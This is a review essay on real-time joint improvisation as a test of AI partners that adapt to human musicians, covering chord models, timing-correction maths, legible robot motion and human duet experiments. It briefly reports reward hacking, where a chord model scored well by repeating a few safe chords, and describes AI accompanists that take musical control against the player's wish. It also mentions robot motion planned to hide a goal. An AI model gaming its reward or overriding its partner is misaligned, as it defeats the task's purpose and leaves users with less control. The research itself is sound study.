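# Real-time joint improvisation as a test of AI that adapts to human partners

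## What joint improvisation asks of an AI partner

In joint improvisation, two or more partners create something together in real time without a script. Examples include jazz, improvised theatre and contact improvisation, a form of dance in which partners find their movements through touch and shared weight. For more than forty years, programmers have been building machines to take the place of one of the partners. Much of that work has been in music, where a delay of a tenth of a second is noticeable.

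Suppose a pianist is improvising a melody in C major while an AI system supplies the chords. In the middle of a phrase, she moves the melody up six semitones, into F sharp major. The two scales share only two notes, so nearly every chord that suited the old key now clashes. The system has to predict her next notes well enough to choose chords for them, let her know which chords are coming so that she can fit her notes to them, and follow her into the new key. *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords* (Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the same shift on chord-playing models in simulation. A model that had only learned to imitate existing songs never recovered, while one further trained with reinforcement learning soon adapted to the new key.

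Prediction is unavoidable because a note has to sound for a moment before anyone, or anything, can identify it. Christopher Raphael's accompaniment program Music Plus One, the subject of *The Informatics Philharmonic*, usually takes 30 to 90 milliseconds to detect the start of a note. Raphael thought it hopeless to build a program that waits for the soloist and then responds, since an accompaniment that ran late by that much throughout would spoil the performance. Chords raise a further difficulty, because the system has to pick each one before it hears the note the chord will support. Wu and colleagues state the condition exactly. Let h be everything both partners have played so far, x the next melody note and y the next chord. Then

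P(x, y | h) = P(x | h) × P(y | h)

Given the shared past h, neither partner's choice can depend on the other's. They can coordinate only by using h to guess what the other is about to do.

Joint improvisation is tightly coupled, meaning the partners act at the same time and each one's next action depends on the other's latest one. In turn-taking, the partners alternate, and only one contributes the main material at a time. Concert pieces with AI often take this form. *Music and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of artistic work, lists a drummer exchanging rhythms with a machine, a jazz pianist in call and response with one, and a beatbox battle. Turn-taking is much easier for the system because it hears the pianist's whole phrase, including any key change, before it has to play. In *ReaLJam* (2025), Scarlatos, Roberts and colleagues reviewed earlier real-time systems and found that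 nearly all relied on turns, a built-in delay or loose coupling.

Human players give each other physical cues that make the guessing easier. In *Human Computer Music Performance*, the computer scientist Roger Dannenberg writes that as a trumpeter he can usually tell when a fellow player is about to come in, because the player raises the trumpet and takes a breath. A chord model can't give such cues, so Scarlatos and colleagues made its upcoming chords scroll down a screen towards a drawn keyboard. A displayed plan is only useful if the system sticks to it, but then the system cannot follow a sudden change of key. When the researchers let the model revise its chords up to the last moment, some of their six musicians felt that its predictions became more accurate, but one said it would "step on your toes".

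In joint improvisation, the leader is the partner whose choices shape the other's next actions more than the reverse, and the roles can switch or be shared. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a simplification in their training, where the melody affects the chords but the chords never affect the melody, so one side always leads. When people improvise together, one side need not always lead. In *Design of a Virtual Player for Joint Improvisation with Humans*, Zhai, Alderisio and colleagues (2016) studied pairs who moved together in a mirroring game with no appointed leader, and close synchrony without a leader marked joint improvisation. An accompanist that follows well therefore has only part of the skill that joint improvisation requires.

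### Three forms of takeover

A takeover occurs when an AI partner sets the direction of the joint activity against the human's wish, or without it.

Some systems lead by design. The composer George Lewis, who built the improvising program Voyager, describes machines meant to "stake out musical territory" and assert positions of their own, in a passage quoted in *AI in Music and Sound* (2025). Other designs lead indirectly. Dannenberg, in *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Music Understanding*, imagines a composer who wants long, sustained tones and writes a program that produces interesting counterpoint only while the player is holding a note. The player soon learns to hold notes. Raphael gives the example of pianists who accompany five-year-old violinists. They model good rhythm and a steady tempo, and have to judge when to follow the child and when to lead. He considered this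 the hardest accompaniment problem in classical music and thought almost no one had worked on it. None of these is a takeover if the human wants to be led. A musician who plays with a program like Lewis's has presumably agreed to some resistance, but the same program would be taking over if the musician had asked for a backing band.

The chord model that stays in C major takes control without being designed to, because it doesn't respond to the pianist, who must now play against it or return to C major. Raphael describes the equivalent fault in timing, where the accompanist reaches a meeting point before the soloist, who must struggle to regain control, "perhaps feeling desperate and irrelevant". His program guards against this by reporting a note only when it calculates a high enough probability that the note has already begun, and by reporting nothing when the timing is unclear. It also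 has to include its own sound in its model of what the microphone picks up, or it can follow its own playing instead of the soloist's.

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler failure. The training reward favoured chords that fit the melody, and a model could score well by repeating a few safe ones. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. The chords fitted, but twelve experienced musicians felt less in control with this model than with a more varied one.

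The last form can occur without any fault during play, because the human has already adapted to the machine. Dannenberg observes that people commonly synchronise to machines, as karaoke singers and street musicians with backing tracks do, because it is so hard to make machines synchronise to people. In the opening scene, the pianist would hear the old chords continue, and so drop F sharp and return to C. A recording would then sound fine, and the usual measure of harmony, the share of time in which the melody note belongs to the chord, would look fine too. Something close to this happened in the simulations by Wu, Brade and colleagues. Their imitation-only model looked strongest when its partner was a melody model that had learned to accommodate it, but the advantage disappeared with human players. A harmony score cannot distinguish an AI that adapted to the human from a human who adapted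 to the AI, so one also has to know which of them changed course.

But a performer may want to adapt to the machine. Laetitia Sonami, also quoted in *AI in Music and Sound*, wants an instrument that is a little wild and compares adapting to it with riding a bull.

### Improvisation as a test

Most generative AI responds to a prompt while the person waits. In live improvisation, an AI partner has to play along with the person without knowing what they will play next. This makes harmonising a melody much harder, since a model that reads the complete melody in advance does it far better than one that doesn't. Learning to imitate finished songs is also poor preparation, because published songs seldom contain mistakes or players recovering from them.

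Joint improvisation also has no single correct response for a machine to memorise and reproduce. *Jazz improvisers' shared understanding* (2014) reports on a saxophonist and a pianist who had never met and who played three versions of the standard "It Could Happen to You" separated by a screen. Interviewers questioned them separately straight afterwards. Two months later, each player rated statements about the performances, drawn from both interviews and from an expert listener, without knowing who had made each one. The players agreed with each other more than chance would predict, but only to a low or moderate degree. They disagreed about how good one of the performances was and who was responsible for it, and both endorsed the listener's statements more than their partner's. The performances were still good. This is a single pair, but it suggests that two people can improvise well without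 sharing an account of what they did.

Errors in joint improvisation show at once. A wrong chord clashes as it sounds, and an experimenter can force one and count the beats until the music fits again. Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues compare this to shoving a legged robot to see whether it stays up. A bad chord in a practice room also hurts nobody, and improvisers may even make use of their mistakes. Hu (2026), in *On Improvisation and Open-Endedness*, interviewed six experts from dance and music, and one of them, a contact improviser, described recycling an awkward movement into the next one instead of stopping. This tolerance complicates the experiment, because a good partner can make a machine's mistake sound intended.

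The test is also limited because failure has few consequences. A pianist who follows the AI into its key loses very little, so her choice is weak evidence of what people do when they have more to lose by giving way. The participants are also mostly skilled volunteers. Most of the twelve musicians in the 2025 study had played for more than ten years, and *A Design Space for Live Music Agents* (Kim, Brade and colleagues, 2026) found that musicians are the intended users of most of the 184 systems it reviewed. An expert recognises that a wrong chord came from the machine and knows several ways to recover. A beginner might well assume the mistake was their own and follow the machine, which would make takeover by surrender more likely among the people researchers test least. Finally, success is a matter of taste. If two professionals cannot agree on whether their own performance was good, small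 differences in average ratings from six or twelve people deserve little weight unless the recordings support them.

### From score followers to learned partners

The accompaniment programs of the 1980s avoided most of these difficulties by starting from a written score. Dannenberg's *An On-Line Algorithm for Real-Time Accompaniment* (1984) introduced a program that stored both the solo and the accompaniment. It compared the pitches it detected with the score, allowing for some mismatches, then worked out the soloist's position and tempo and played its own part to match. Later programs followed the soloist more accurately and timed the accompaniment better. Music Plus One learns over several rehearsals where a soloist tends to speed up and slow down, and it can handle wrong notes and even a repeated bar. Such programs can adapt only to the soloist's timing. The notes stay as the composer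 wrote them, and the program would treat a sudden move to F sharp as a string of errors.

In later work on score following, Dannenberg and his student Lorin Grubb extended the method to ensembles and tested it by playing trios with the computer and deliberately drifting apart. The program could not determine which of them to follow. They then changed it to count the computer as a member of the ensemble, so that when one human strayed, the computer and the other human formed a majority and the program ignored the player who had strayed. This makes sense with a written score, where that player is probably lost, but in an improvisation the same player may be introducing a new idea.

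Improvising programs could also change the notes. Voyager did this by rules. GenJam, from the 1990s, traded four-bar phrases with a soloist. OMax recombined what the musician had just played, though a second person at the controls often had to decide when it came in and which material it used. ImproteK worked from a chord progression agreed beforehand. Each could respond to the player within limits its makers had set. ImproteK could not have followed a pianist who left the agreed chords, and OMax would have had nothing to recombine in a new key until she had played in it.

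Learned models pick up what fits from large collections of music. BachDuet, in 2020, used a small network running locally to play a second line against a human's in real time, in the style of Bach. RL-Duet, from the same year, used reinforcement learning, but in its simulated tests it was given the first few notes of the correct accompaniment. ReaLchords did without those notes, and ReaLJam let musicians play with the model. These models can adapt to a new key and to their own mistakes, as the opening scene requires. They are weaker on anything longer than a phrase. Players of ReaLJam complained that it took little account of song structure and did not pick up a four-bar pattern. The newest systems, such as *LiveBand* (2026), generate the accompaniment directly as sound. *Towards Real-Time Human-AI Musical Co-Performance* (2026) describes another, in which a remote server returns accompaniment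 while a musician plays, such as a bass line for a drummer. The paper still describes real-time accompaniment with AI models as largely an open problem.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how people and machines share the lead, and they are not equally reliable. Researchers use formal models to define precisely what leading, following and signalling could consist of, and experiments on people improvising together to test whether anyone behaves that way. With robots and virtual partners, experimenters can change one partner's behaviour while keeping other conditions constant. Developers of music models test them first in simulation, where the simulated partner may adapt too readily, and then with a few musicians for a minute or two at a time. Experiments with games and shared drawing address the same question outside music. Researchers who follow performers and classes for months see habits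 form that short trials would miss, but they usually have no comparison group. Surveys and interviews record what builders have made and what improvisers say they want from a partner.

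## Models of leading, following and signalling

Psychologists use a simple model to measure how much each partner in a duet adapts to the other's timing. They developed it to describe people tapping a finger in time with a metronome, and later applied it to musicians playing together.

### Correcting a timing gap

Suppose two musicians are trying to play each note together, and on one beat the first plays 40 milliseconds after the second. On the next beat, the late player comes in a little sooner than planned and the early player waits a little. The linear phase correction model assumes that each player removes a fixed fraction, called the correction gain, of the last gap. Van der Steen and Keller (2013), in *The ADaptation and Anticipation Model (ADAM) of sensorimotor synchronization*, put typical estimates for people between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the tempo, the task and the estimation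 method.

Let d be the gap, positive when player 1 is late. Let T be the interval both players intend to leave between beats, and let a1 and a2 be their gains. Then

player 1's next interval = T − a1·d

player 2's next interval = T + a2·d

Adding the difference between these intervals to the old gap gives

next gap = d(1 − a1 − a2)

If each player corrects 0.3 of the gap between them, a gap of 40 ms shrinks to 16 ms on the next beat and 6.4 ms on the one after. If each corrects the whole gap, they pass each other, and the gap alternates between 40 ms and −40 ms indefinitely.

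Real players are never perfectly regular, so every beat adds a new random error. Wing, Endo and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal feedback correction in string quartet synchronization*, give the conditions under which a duo still stays together. The two gains must add up to more than 0 and less than 2, and the gap varies least when they add up to exactly 1. If the gains sum to s and each beat's new errors add variance v to the gap, the variance of the gap settles in the long run at v / (s(2 − s)). At s = 1 this is just v, because the players have corrected all the older errors. Two players who each correct by 0.3 end up with a variance only 19% higher, so a fairly wide range of total correction works nearly as well as the best. Only the sum of the gains affects this variance, so how the partners divide the correction does not change how tightly they play, though it does determine whose tempo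 they play at.

### Who sets the tempo

Now let the players want different tempos, with intended intervals T1 and T2. The gap no longer shrinks to nothing. It settles at (T1 − T2)/(a1 + a2), where the two players' corrections exactly make up for the difference between their clocks, and both then play at the interval

(a2·T1 + a1·T2) / (a1 + a2)

The shared tempo settles closer to that of the player who adapts less, because each player's preferred interval is weighted by the *other* player's gain. If a human wants 500 ms between beats (120 beats per minute) and corrects with a gain of 0.4, while a machine is set to 480 ms (125 beats per minute) and corrects with a gain of 0.1, they settle at (0.1 × 500 + 0.4 × 480)/0.5 = 484 ms, four fifths of the way to the machine's interval. With the gains swapped, they settle at 496 ms.

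| Human's gain | Machine's gain | Shared interval | Human plays late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 480 ms | 50 ms |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 484 ms | 40 ms |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 490 ms | 25 ms |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 492 ms | 20 ms |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 496 ms | 40 ms |
| 0 | 0.4 | 500 ms | 50 ms |

The rows for 484 ms and 496 ms have the same gap, and the human sounds after the machine in both. A listener who assumed that the leader sounds first would name the machine each time, although in one case the human has most of the control over the tempo. *Preceding and trailing role-taking in dyad synchronization using finger tapping* also distinguishes sounding first from controlling the tempo. It cites a string quartet in which the first violin followed the cello's tempo and the viola followed the first violin's, while the first violin and cello both sounded some 10 to 15 ms before the second violin and viola.

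A designer who wants a deferential machine can't rely on the machine's gain alone, because the result also depends on how much the human corrects. When the machine corrects by 0.4, a person who corrects by 0.1 has most of the control over the tempo, but a person who corrects by 0.4 has only half. The same setting could therefore feel obedient to a confident soloist and pushy to an accommodating one. Turning the gain up to the maximum doesn't solve this. With a human at 0.4 and a machine at 1, the pair settles at about 494 ms, still short of what the human wanted, and the gap now alternates between early and late as it closes.

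The machine doesn't follow the human completely because its internal clock is still set to 480 ms. To do so, it has to adjust that clock, which researchers call period correction. If it adds a fifth of each gap to its own interval, a 40 ms gap moves its clock from 480 to 488 ms. The adjustments stop only when the gap is zero and both are playing at the human's 500 ms, so the human alone sets the tempo. In experiments that van der Steen and Keller describe, people tapping with a virtual partner of this kind had to keep the tempo steady themselves because the partner was liable to drift. An experienced player might like that, but a beginner who speeds up in the easy bars would get an accompanist that speeds up too.

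The model measures how much one partner leads by the share of the tempo difference that the other partner closes. This measure alone can't identify a takeover, which also depends on what the human wanted. *Real-time piano accompaniment system performing with itself* (Armstrong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a situation close to the one in the formula. Two AI pianists start at different tempos, with different degrees of reactivity, and adjust to each other. Neither system has information about whether its partner is a person or a machine.

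### How well the model describes musicians

Wing and colleagues tested the model on two professional string quartets. Each quartet played the same 48 notes of Haydn fifteen times, varying the phrasing each time without rehearsing or discussing it. All four instruments play the same rhythm for nearly the whole excerpt, so almost every note gives a timing gap for each pair of players. The researchers used these gaps to estimate how strongly each player corrected towards each of the others. In a group of N players who all correct equally, the best correction gain is 1/N, or 0.25 for a quartet. The averages were slightly lower, at 0.19 and 0.23.

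The quartets differed in how they shared the correcting. In one, the first violinist corrected by 0.11 on average and the other three by 0.21, and her notes came about 12 ms ahead of theirs. In the other, all four players corrected by about 0.23, and the first violinist led by only 3 ms. Wing and colleagues call the first quartet autocratic and the second democratic. They consider both approaches musically valid, since the first violin has the tune in this passage but no longer plays it as a solo. Two quartets are a small sample, but they show that correction gains can reveal a difference in leadership that isn't specified in the score.

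A newer test is more troubling for designers of AI partners. In *Phase correction in violin ensemble performance*, Li, Ward and colleagues (2026) had nine amateur violinists play the melody of the same Haydn excerpt over headphones with two unseen violinists. The accompanying part was always a recording, while the other melody player was sometimes live and sometimes recorded. Because a recording can't adjust its timing, the researchers expected participants to compensate by correcting more, but they found no such increase. The average correction gain was 0.20. Participants correctly judged whether the melody was live or recorded on only 60.5% of trials, against 50% for guessing, although they rated the live player's influence on them as more positive. It seems that a person can play along with a partner that never adjusts, let it set the tempo entirely, and often not realise. The setting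 made this easier, since nobody could see anyone and the duo had been told to play without expression.

The equation for the steady gap also predicts that partners whose natural tempos differ more will play further apart. *Endogenous rhythms influence musicians' and non-musicians' interpersonal synchrony* (Tranchant, Scholler and Palmer, 2022) reports this pattern in pairs who tapped a familiar melody together after each had tapped it alone at a comfortable speed. The effect was larger for pairs without musical training, as the equation would predict if untrained people correct less. The researchers instead explain the results with coupled oscillators, a rival family of models in which each player is modelled as a continuous cycle that influences the other's. Such models suit the smooth movements of dance or the mirror game better than a model that corrects timing only at each beat.

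People who tap together tend to speed up, and *Joint rushing alters internal timekeeping in non-musicians and musicians* points out that the usual phase correction models don't predict this, because they treat early and late taps alike. One proposed explanation is that people adjust within the current beat. The later tapper can hurry on hearing the earlier tap, but the earlier tapper has already played. In the quartets, the phase correction model also accounted for only 34% and 14% of the variance in the timing gaps. The same fitting procedure still accounted for 10% and 4% after Wing and colleagues shuffled the order of the notes, which removed any real correction.

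A more basic limit for improvisation is that the model needs notes that the players intend to sound together, but doesn't specify which notes those are. Li and colleagues saw a hint of this problem when they gave the accompanying violin a cross-rhythm. Eight of the nine participants then corrected less towards it when the melody was live. Pitch is harder still. A human who wants a 500 ms interval and a machine set to 480 ms can settle on 490 ms, a small change for both. A pianist in F sharp major and a machine in C major have no halfway key, so one must give way entirely or they clash. Disputes over musical ideas are therefore more likely than disputes over tempo to end with a clear winner, and a machine that compromises fairly on tempo could still dominate the harmony.

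### Anticipation and the ADAM model

Correction only works on errors that have already happened. Suppose a singer slows down by making each beat 10 ms longer than the last, without adjusting to her accompanist. If the accompanist corrects half of each gap between their beats but keeps its own beat length fixed, it will get ahead of her by about 20 ms more on every beat. If it also changes its beat length by a fifth of each gap, the error levels off at 50 ms for as long as she keeps slowing. To be on time, the accompanist has to predict when her next beat will come.

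ADAM, the adaptation and anticipation model that van der Steen and Keller proposed, combines the two abilities. Its adaptation part uses the phase and period correction described above. Its anticipation part fits a straight line through at least three of the partner's most recent intervals and extends the line by one beat. After intervals of 500, 510 and 520 ms, it predicts 530 ms. A third part, the joint internal model, compares ADAM's planned next interval with the partner's predicted one. ADAM plays the planned interval unless the two differ by more than a set threshold, in which case it uses either the correction or the prediction, whichever the experimenter has chosen as the default.

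People also appear to both predict and track tempo changes. To tell which a person is doing, researchers compare the person's intervals with those of a sequence whose tempo changes. A predictor's intervals correlate more strongly with the sequence's current intervals, and a tracker's with its previous ones. Dividing the first correlation by the second gives a ratio above 1 for a predictor and below 1 for a tracker. This ratio tends to be higher in people with more musical experience, and it helps explain how closely two people synchronise with each other.

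Harry and Keller (2019), in *Tutorial and simulations with ADAM*, simulated two such agents playing together, each with an internal tempo plan. When the plans matched, correction alone produced ideal synchronisation, even if both plans changed tempo. When one agent planned a steady tempo and the other a changing one, anticipation played a key part. Improvisers have no agreed plan, so they are probably closer to the mismatched case, where an AI partner that can correct but not anticipate would perform worst.

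Prediction also carries a risk, because a wrong forecast can partly make itself come true. If the singer in the example returns to 500 ms when ADAM predicted 530, an accompanist that relies on the prediction plays 30 ms late. A singer who corrects for 40% of the gap would then delay her next beat by 12 ms. A program that checked its predictions against what she did next would underestimate its error. A machine's accuracy in predicting its partner therefore doesn't prove that it is following her, since some of that accuracy may come from her adjusting to the machine.

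### Signalling and legible movement

Players can also make themselves easier to predict. *Human Sensorimotor Communication* (Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo, 2013) presents a theory of how people do this. It defines signalling as intentionally changing one's own movement in a way that conveys information to someone else, typically a partner. For example, a volleyball player may exaggerate a pass so that her teammates can tell where it is going, and someone carrying a table may push it slightly in the direction he wants to go. In both cases, the same movement performs the task and conveys the information.

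An exaggerated movement can signal a goal to a partner, but it takes more effort and may miss its target. In the theory, the signaller weighs how far the exaggerated movement departs from the most efficient one against the probability that the partner will recognise the goal, which the signaller estimates by imagining what the partner sees. So the signaller should exaggerate when the partner is uncertain and stop once the partner has understood.

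Pezzulo and colleagues compared the theory with data from an earlier experiment, in which pairs of people reached for a bottle together and only one of them, the leader, knew whether to grasp it at the top or the bottom. Leaders moved their hands higher than necessary when reaching for the top and lower than necessary when reaching for the bottom. The model reproduced these paths poorly without signalling and best when the amount of signalling changed during the reach. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that leaders may have stopped signalling when they saw that the follower understood. The model can't test this because it doesn't include the follower's response.

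*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) draws a related distinction between predictable motion, which an observer would expect if they already knew the robot's goal, and legible motion, which lets an observer infer the goal from the movement. Experiments supported the prediction of the paper's model that the two can conflict.

A small example shows how. A robot and a person are improvising on two drums, and the person wants to hit whichever drum the robot doesn't. Both drums are some way ahead of the robot's arm, and the person thinks either is equally likely. Suppose she expects the arm to begin its movement in these proportions:

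| Start of the movement | If heading for the left drum | If heading for the right drum |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Swing to the left | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Swing to the right | 0.02 | 0.18 |

She expects a straight start whichever drum the robot has chosen, so it leaves her at 50–50. A swing to the left is unusual even for a robot heading left, but it is more informative, because by Bayes' rule it raises the probability of the left drum to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.02), or 90%.

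The result also depends on what she believed beforehand. If the robot has been hitting the left drum for a while and she is already 90% sure it will do so again, a swing to the left makes her nearly 99% sure, which is hardly worth the effort. If it is about to switch to the right drum, an equally wide swing to the right makes her only 50% sure of the switch. A partner therefore has to signal more strongly when changing direction than when carrying on as before. An AI partner that signals every move equally will be least clear when it changes direction, which is when clarity matters most.

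Exaggerating a robot's movement makes its goal clearer only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) showed people robot movements with different degrees of exaggeration. Legibility increased significantly as long as the movement stayed within a limit on how surprising it could be. Past that limit, the movement became confusing, and people grew less confident that they knew the robot's goal. Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), reports that predictable and legible motion improved task performance and subjective ratings such as trust or comfort in physical collaboration with people. The thesis also extends the same mathematics to deception, where the robot computes which movement will hide its goal instead of revealing it.

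Something similar should hold for harmony, although the research was on arm movements. An accompanist who wants to move from C major to G major can play a C major chord, which belongs to both keys and so doesn't signal the change. A D major chord does signal it, because it contains an F sharp, which belongs to G major and not to C major, but the F sharp may clash with an F in the melody.

A robot can signal its intentions clearly without yielding to its partner. If it signals that it is heading for the left drum and then goes there whatever the person does, she only learns sooner that she will have to give way. To yield, the robot would also have to infer from her movements which drum she wants, a problem that researchers study as assistance games.

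### Estimating influence from recordings

Phase correction assumes a particular way of adapting. Granger causality is a more general test of whether one partner's past helps to predict what the other does next. An analyst first predicts the machine's next interval from its own recent intervals, then adds the human's recent intervals and checks how much the error falls. The usual measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances, so a drop from 100 to 64 ms² gives ln(100/64) = 0.45. If adding the machine's past to a prediction of the human's next interval reduces the error variance only from 100 to 96 ms², the measure in that direction is 0.04, and the human appears to be leading.

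Transfer entropy makes the same comparison in terms of uncertainty, and it doesn't require the relationship to be linear:

influence of human on machine = (uncertainty about the machine's next action, given its own past) − (uncertainty about it, given both pasts)

When a human's melody goes up or down at random and a machine copies each move one beat later, the machine's past moves don't help predict its next one, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the human's last move removes that uncertainty, so the influence is one bit from human to machine and zero in the other direction. If the machine copies correctly nine times out of ten, the influence falls to 0.53 bits. Empowerment, a related quantity used in game experiments, measures how much influence a person could have had rather than how much they did have.

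Both methods can handle pitch, loudness or movement as well as timing, which makes them attractive for improvisation, but they need a lot of data. Two minutes of music at 120 beats per minute contain 240 beats, while two notes of history from each of two players, with twelve possible pitches per note, can combine in 20,736 ways. An analyst therefore has to simplify the music drastically before estimating anything. Even then, the estimate will seldom be exactly zero, so it needs to be compared with shuffled data, as Wing and colleagues did.

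A common cause can make both methods show influence where there is none. Suppose the human and the machine can't hear each other but both hear the same drum track, whose patterns change at random. The human responds to each change after one beat and the machine after two. The human's last move then predicts the machine's next one perfectly, so transfer entropy is one bit, the same as when the machine was copying. Granger causality also shows a false influence. If the analyst has a recording of the drum track and includes it in both predictions, the false influence disappears.

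Many common causes in music aren't on any recording. Two jazz musicians who know the same tune will both prepare for the bridge, and whoever prepares first will seem to have led the other. In the Haydn recordings, a shared sense of phrasing made the players of one quartet speed up and slow down together every two bars. Wing and colleagues removed effects of tempo and metre like these before correlating one player's intervals with another's. An improvisation happens only once, so there are no repetitions from which to estimate and remove such a pattern.

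Good anticipation can also hide influence. If a machine perfectly predicts how a singer will slow down, it slows on the same beats, and their intervals become identical. Her past intervals then don't help predict the machine's next interval any better than its own past intervals do, so both methods detect no influence, although the machine is following her completely. If the machine slows slightly too early, it may even appear to be leading.

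Knowing who is supposed to lead doesn't show who is adapting to whom. Wing and colleagues discuss a study of piano duets in which the experimenters appointed one player as leader. The leaders played slightly ahead, but the correlations between the players' intervals were equally strong in both directions, which suggests that each was correcting for the other. Asking the players is no more reliable, since the saxophonist and pianist in *Jazz improvisers' shared understanding* disagreed about who was responsible for one of their performances. A more reliable method is to change one partner's part at a randomly chosen moment, as with the forced key change in the tests of ReaLchords, and see whether the other partner's playing changes in response. Because the experimenter makes the change at random, a shared tune or drum track can't explain the response.

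## Experiments on people improvising together

In *The mirror game as a paradigm*, Noy, Dekel and Alon (2011) studied how a leader affects joint improvisation by having the same two people improvise with a leader and then without one. They used a theatre exercise in which two actors face each other and try to move as mirror images.

### The mirror game

Whole-body movement is hard to measure, so the researchers reduced the game to one dimension. Each player slid a handle along a half-metre track, facing a partner who did the same on a parallel track. Pairs played nine one-minute rounds without speaking, some with a leader and some without. They were asked to enjoy creating synchronised and interesting motion. The experts were actors and musicians with more than ten years of experience in joint improvisation. Lior Noy, a neuroscientist and improvising actor, describes the sessions in a later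 essay, *The Mirror Game*.

The experts did better without a leader. They invented complex movements while staying within 40 milliseconds of each other. Noy gives the fastest human reaction time as about 100 milliseconds, so they must have been predicting each other. When one of them led, the follower's hand wobbled around the leader's smooth path two or three times a second. Noy calls this wobble jitter and compares the follower to a dog that chases a rabbit and overshoots at every turn because it is reacting to where the rabbit was. Jitter is a useful sign of following because it can be seen in the movement itself, regardless of what the players were told or believe about who led.

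In the rounds without a leader, the experts sometimes swapped the lead without any signal from the experimenters. Even these very experienced pairs spent only about 15% of the time in what Noy and colleagues call co-confident motion, in which neither player showed jitter and both moved smoothly and in step. These periods usually lasted 5 to 20 seconds, and the players often developed the movement, for example by speeding up, until it broke down.

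In *Mirroring improvised hand movements in a dyad*, Himberg found much the same with people who stood face to face and pointed their index fingers at each other. Followers trailed by about 0.3 seconds, and jitter was 23% lower under shared leadership than in followers. *Coordinated Interpersonal Behaviour in Collective Dance Improvisation* cites further replications. It also reports similar smooth motion among expert dancers in a four-person version, after an exercise that encouraged them to coordinate.

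The researchers' mathematical model represents each player as the sum of two controllers. A reactive controller pulls the hand towards the current position of the partner's hand, and a predictive controller learns the partner's movement and aims for where the partner's hand will be next. These resemble the correction and anticipation in ADAM. When the predictions are good, the reactive controller has almost nothing to correct and the jitter stops. In simulation, two linked copies of the model fell into co-confident motion, so two partners who each predict the other well are enough to produce that state.

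*Individuality and Togetherness in Joint Improvised Motion* (Hart, Noy and colleagues, 2014) found that each person, when leading, had a characteristic way of speeding up and slowing down within a stroke. In moments of togetherness, both players dropped their own pattern for a common one. Scoring an AI partner only on smoothness and synchrony would therefore reward it for moving blandly, and would probably encourage the human to do the same.

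People with no improvisation experience showed the opposite pattern to the experts. Without a leader, they were less synchronised, used a smaller range of movement, and almost never reached co-confident motion. Leading together seems to be an acquired skill. A beginner might do better with an AI partner that clearly leads or follows than with one that tries to share the lead.

### A live partner and a recorded one

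Unlike mirror-game players, musicians don't have to match each other. Setzler and Goldstone (2020), in *Coordination and Consonance Between Interacting, Improvising Musicians*, studied 28 professional jazz pianists in New York who improvised duets with no agreed tune, key or tempo. In 50 duets, two pianists played live. In the other 86, one pianist played along with a recording of someone from an earlier live duet, called a ghost partner. The duets lasted nearly six minutes on average. The pianists knew that both kinds of duet existed but not which kind they were playing. Comparing the two kinds isolates mutual adaptation, in which both partners adjust to each other at once.

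Of the 26 pianists whose ratings the researchers compared, 24 found the live partner easier to coordinate with and 21 rated the live music higher. The researchers also played 30-second clips to 101 students and 21 jazz musicians, who enjoyed the live duets more even though they couldn't tell better than chance which were live. These listeners also heard the ghost as leading, and the pianists rated themselves as more supportive when playing with one. Because the ghost was a recording, only the live pianist could adapt, so the ghost led without any intent, just as a machine with a correction gain of zero sets the whole tempo.

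The effect on the notes was smaller than the ratings might suggest. Setzler and Goldstone scored how stable a set of pitches sounds. A C major chord scores 0.65, but C major and F sharp major together score 0.13. They then subtracted the average score of the two separate parts from the score of the combination:

emergent consonance = consonance of both parts together − average consonance of each part alone

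If the F sharp major chord also scores 0.65 alone, the clash between the pianist and the chord model in the opening example scores 0.13 − 0.65 = −0.52. On average, live duets scored only 0.011 higher than ghost duets, about a fiftieth of the size of that clash. Live pairs also placed their notes closer together in time, but the live and ghost distributions of timing gaps never differed by more than 2.4 percentage points. Pianists tended to play more notes when their partner did, with an average correlation of 0.39 across the duets. This correlation was 0.13 lower with a ghost, which was the clearest difference between live and ghost duets.

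The ghosts also provide a check on the methods for estimating influence, because a recording can influence the live pianist but can't be influenced in return. Setzler and Goldstone shifted one part against the other in time and found that the live pianists harmonised with the ghosts' earlier notes more than the ghosts did with the live pianists' earlier notes. A Granger causality analysis gave the same result. In the live duets, the two pianists influenced each other about equally.

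The recorded pianist had been playing with someone else, leaving gaps for that partner and following changes that the live pianist never heard. Some of the awkwardness may come from these misplaced responses rather than from the recording's inability to respond to the live pianist. Recordings of pianists improvising alone would help to separate these two causes.

### What partners share and what they keep

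*Music Between Two Minds* (Daikoku, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that human improvisers don't match their partners in everything, even if they match each other's activity. An AI partner designed to match everything may therefore behave differently from a human one. The study examined 530 solos by six professional duos playing the jazz standard "Autumn Leaves". The partners took turns to solo, so the results concern turn-taking rather than tight coupling. The recordings come from Moran and Keller's *Improvising Duos* (2016), a dataset for which the musicians were told to include short unaccompanied solos.

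Daikoku and colleagues trained a statistical model on 456 other jazz solos and used it to estimate how likely each note was, given the one before. The surprise of a note is

surprise = −log₂(probability of the note)

so a note that the model expects half the time carries 1 bit of surprise, and one that it expects an eighth of the time carries 3. The model also measures uncertainty, meaning how open the choice of next note was. The researchers calculated both separately for pitch and rhythm.

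Given one solo by each partner, a classifier would pick out the right player about 87% of the time using pitch, but only 52% using rhythm, barely better than guessing. Rhythm depended on the performance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rhythmic distance between a solo and the partner's next solo averaged 0.116, but it rose to 0.161 when the researchers instead paired the solo with one from the partner's neighbouring take. During a take, the two players' rhythms drifted together away from where they had started.

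The partners also compensated for each other. When one player's solo was more surprising than that player's average, the partner's next solo tended to be less surprising than the partner's own average. The average correlation was −0.23 for rhythm and −0.15 for pitch, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled each player's solos. The effect appeared in all six duos, but it was weak, since a correlation of −0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation.

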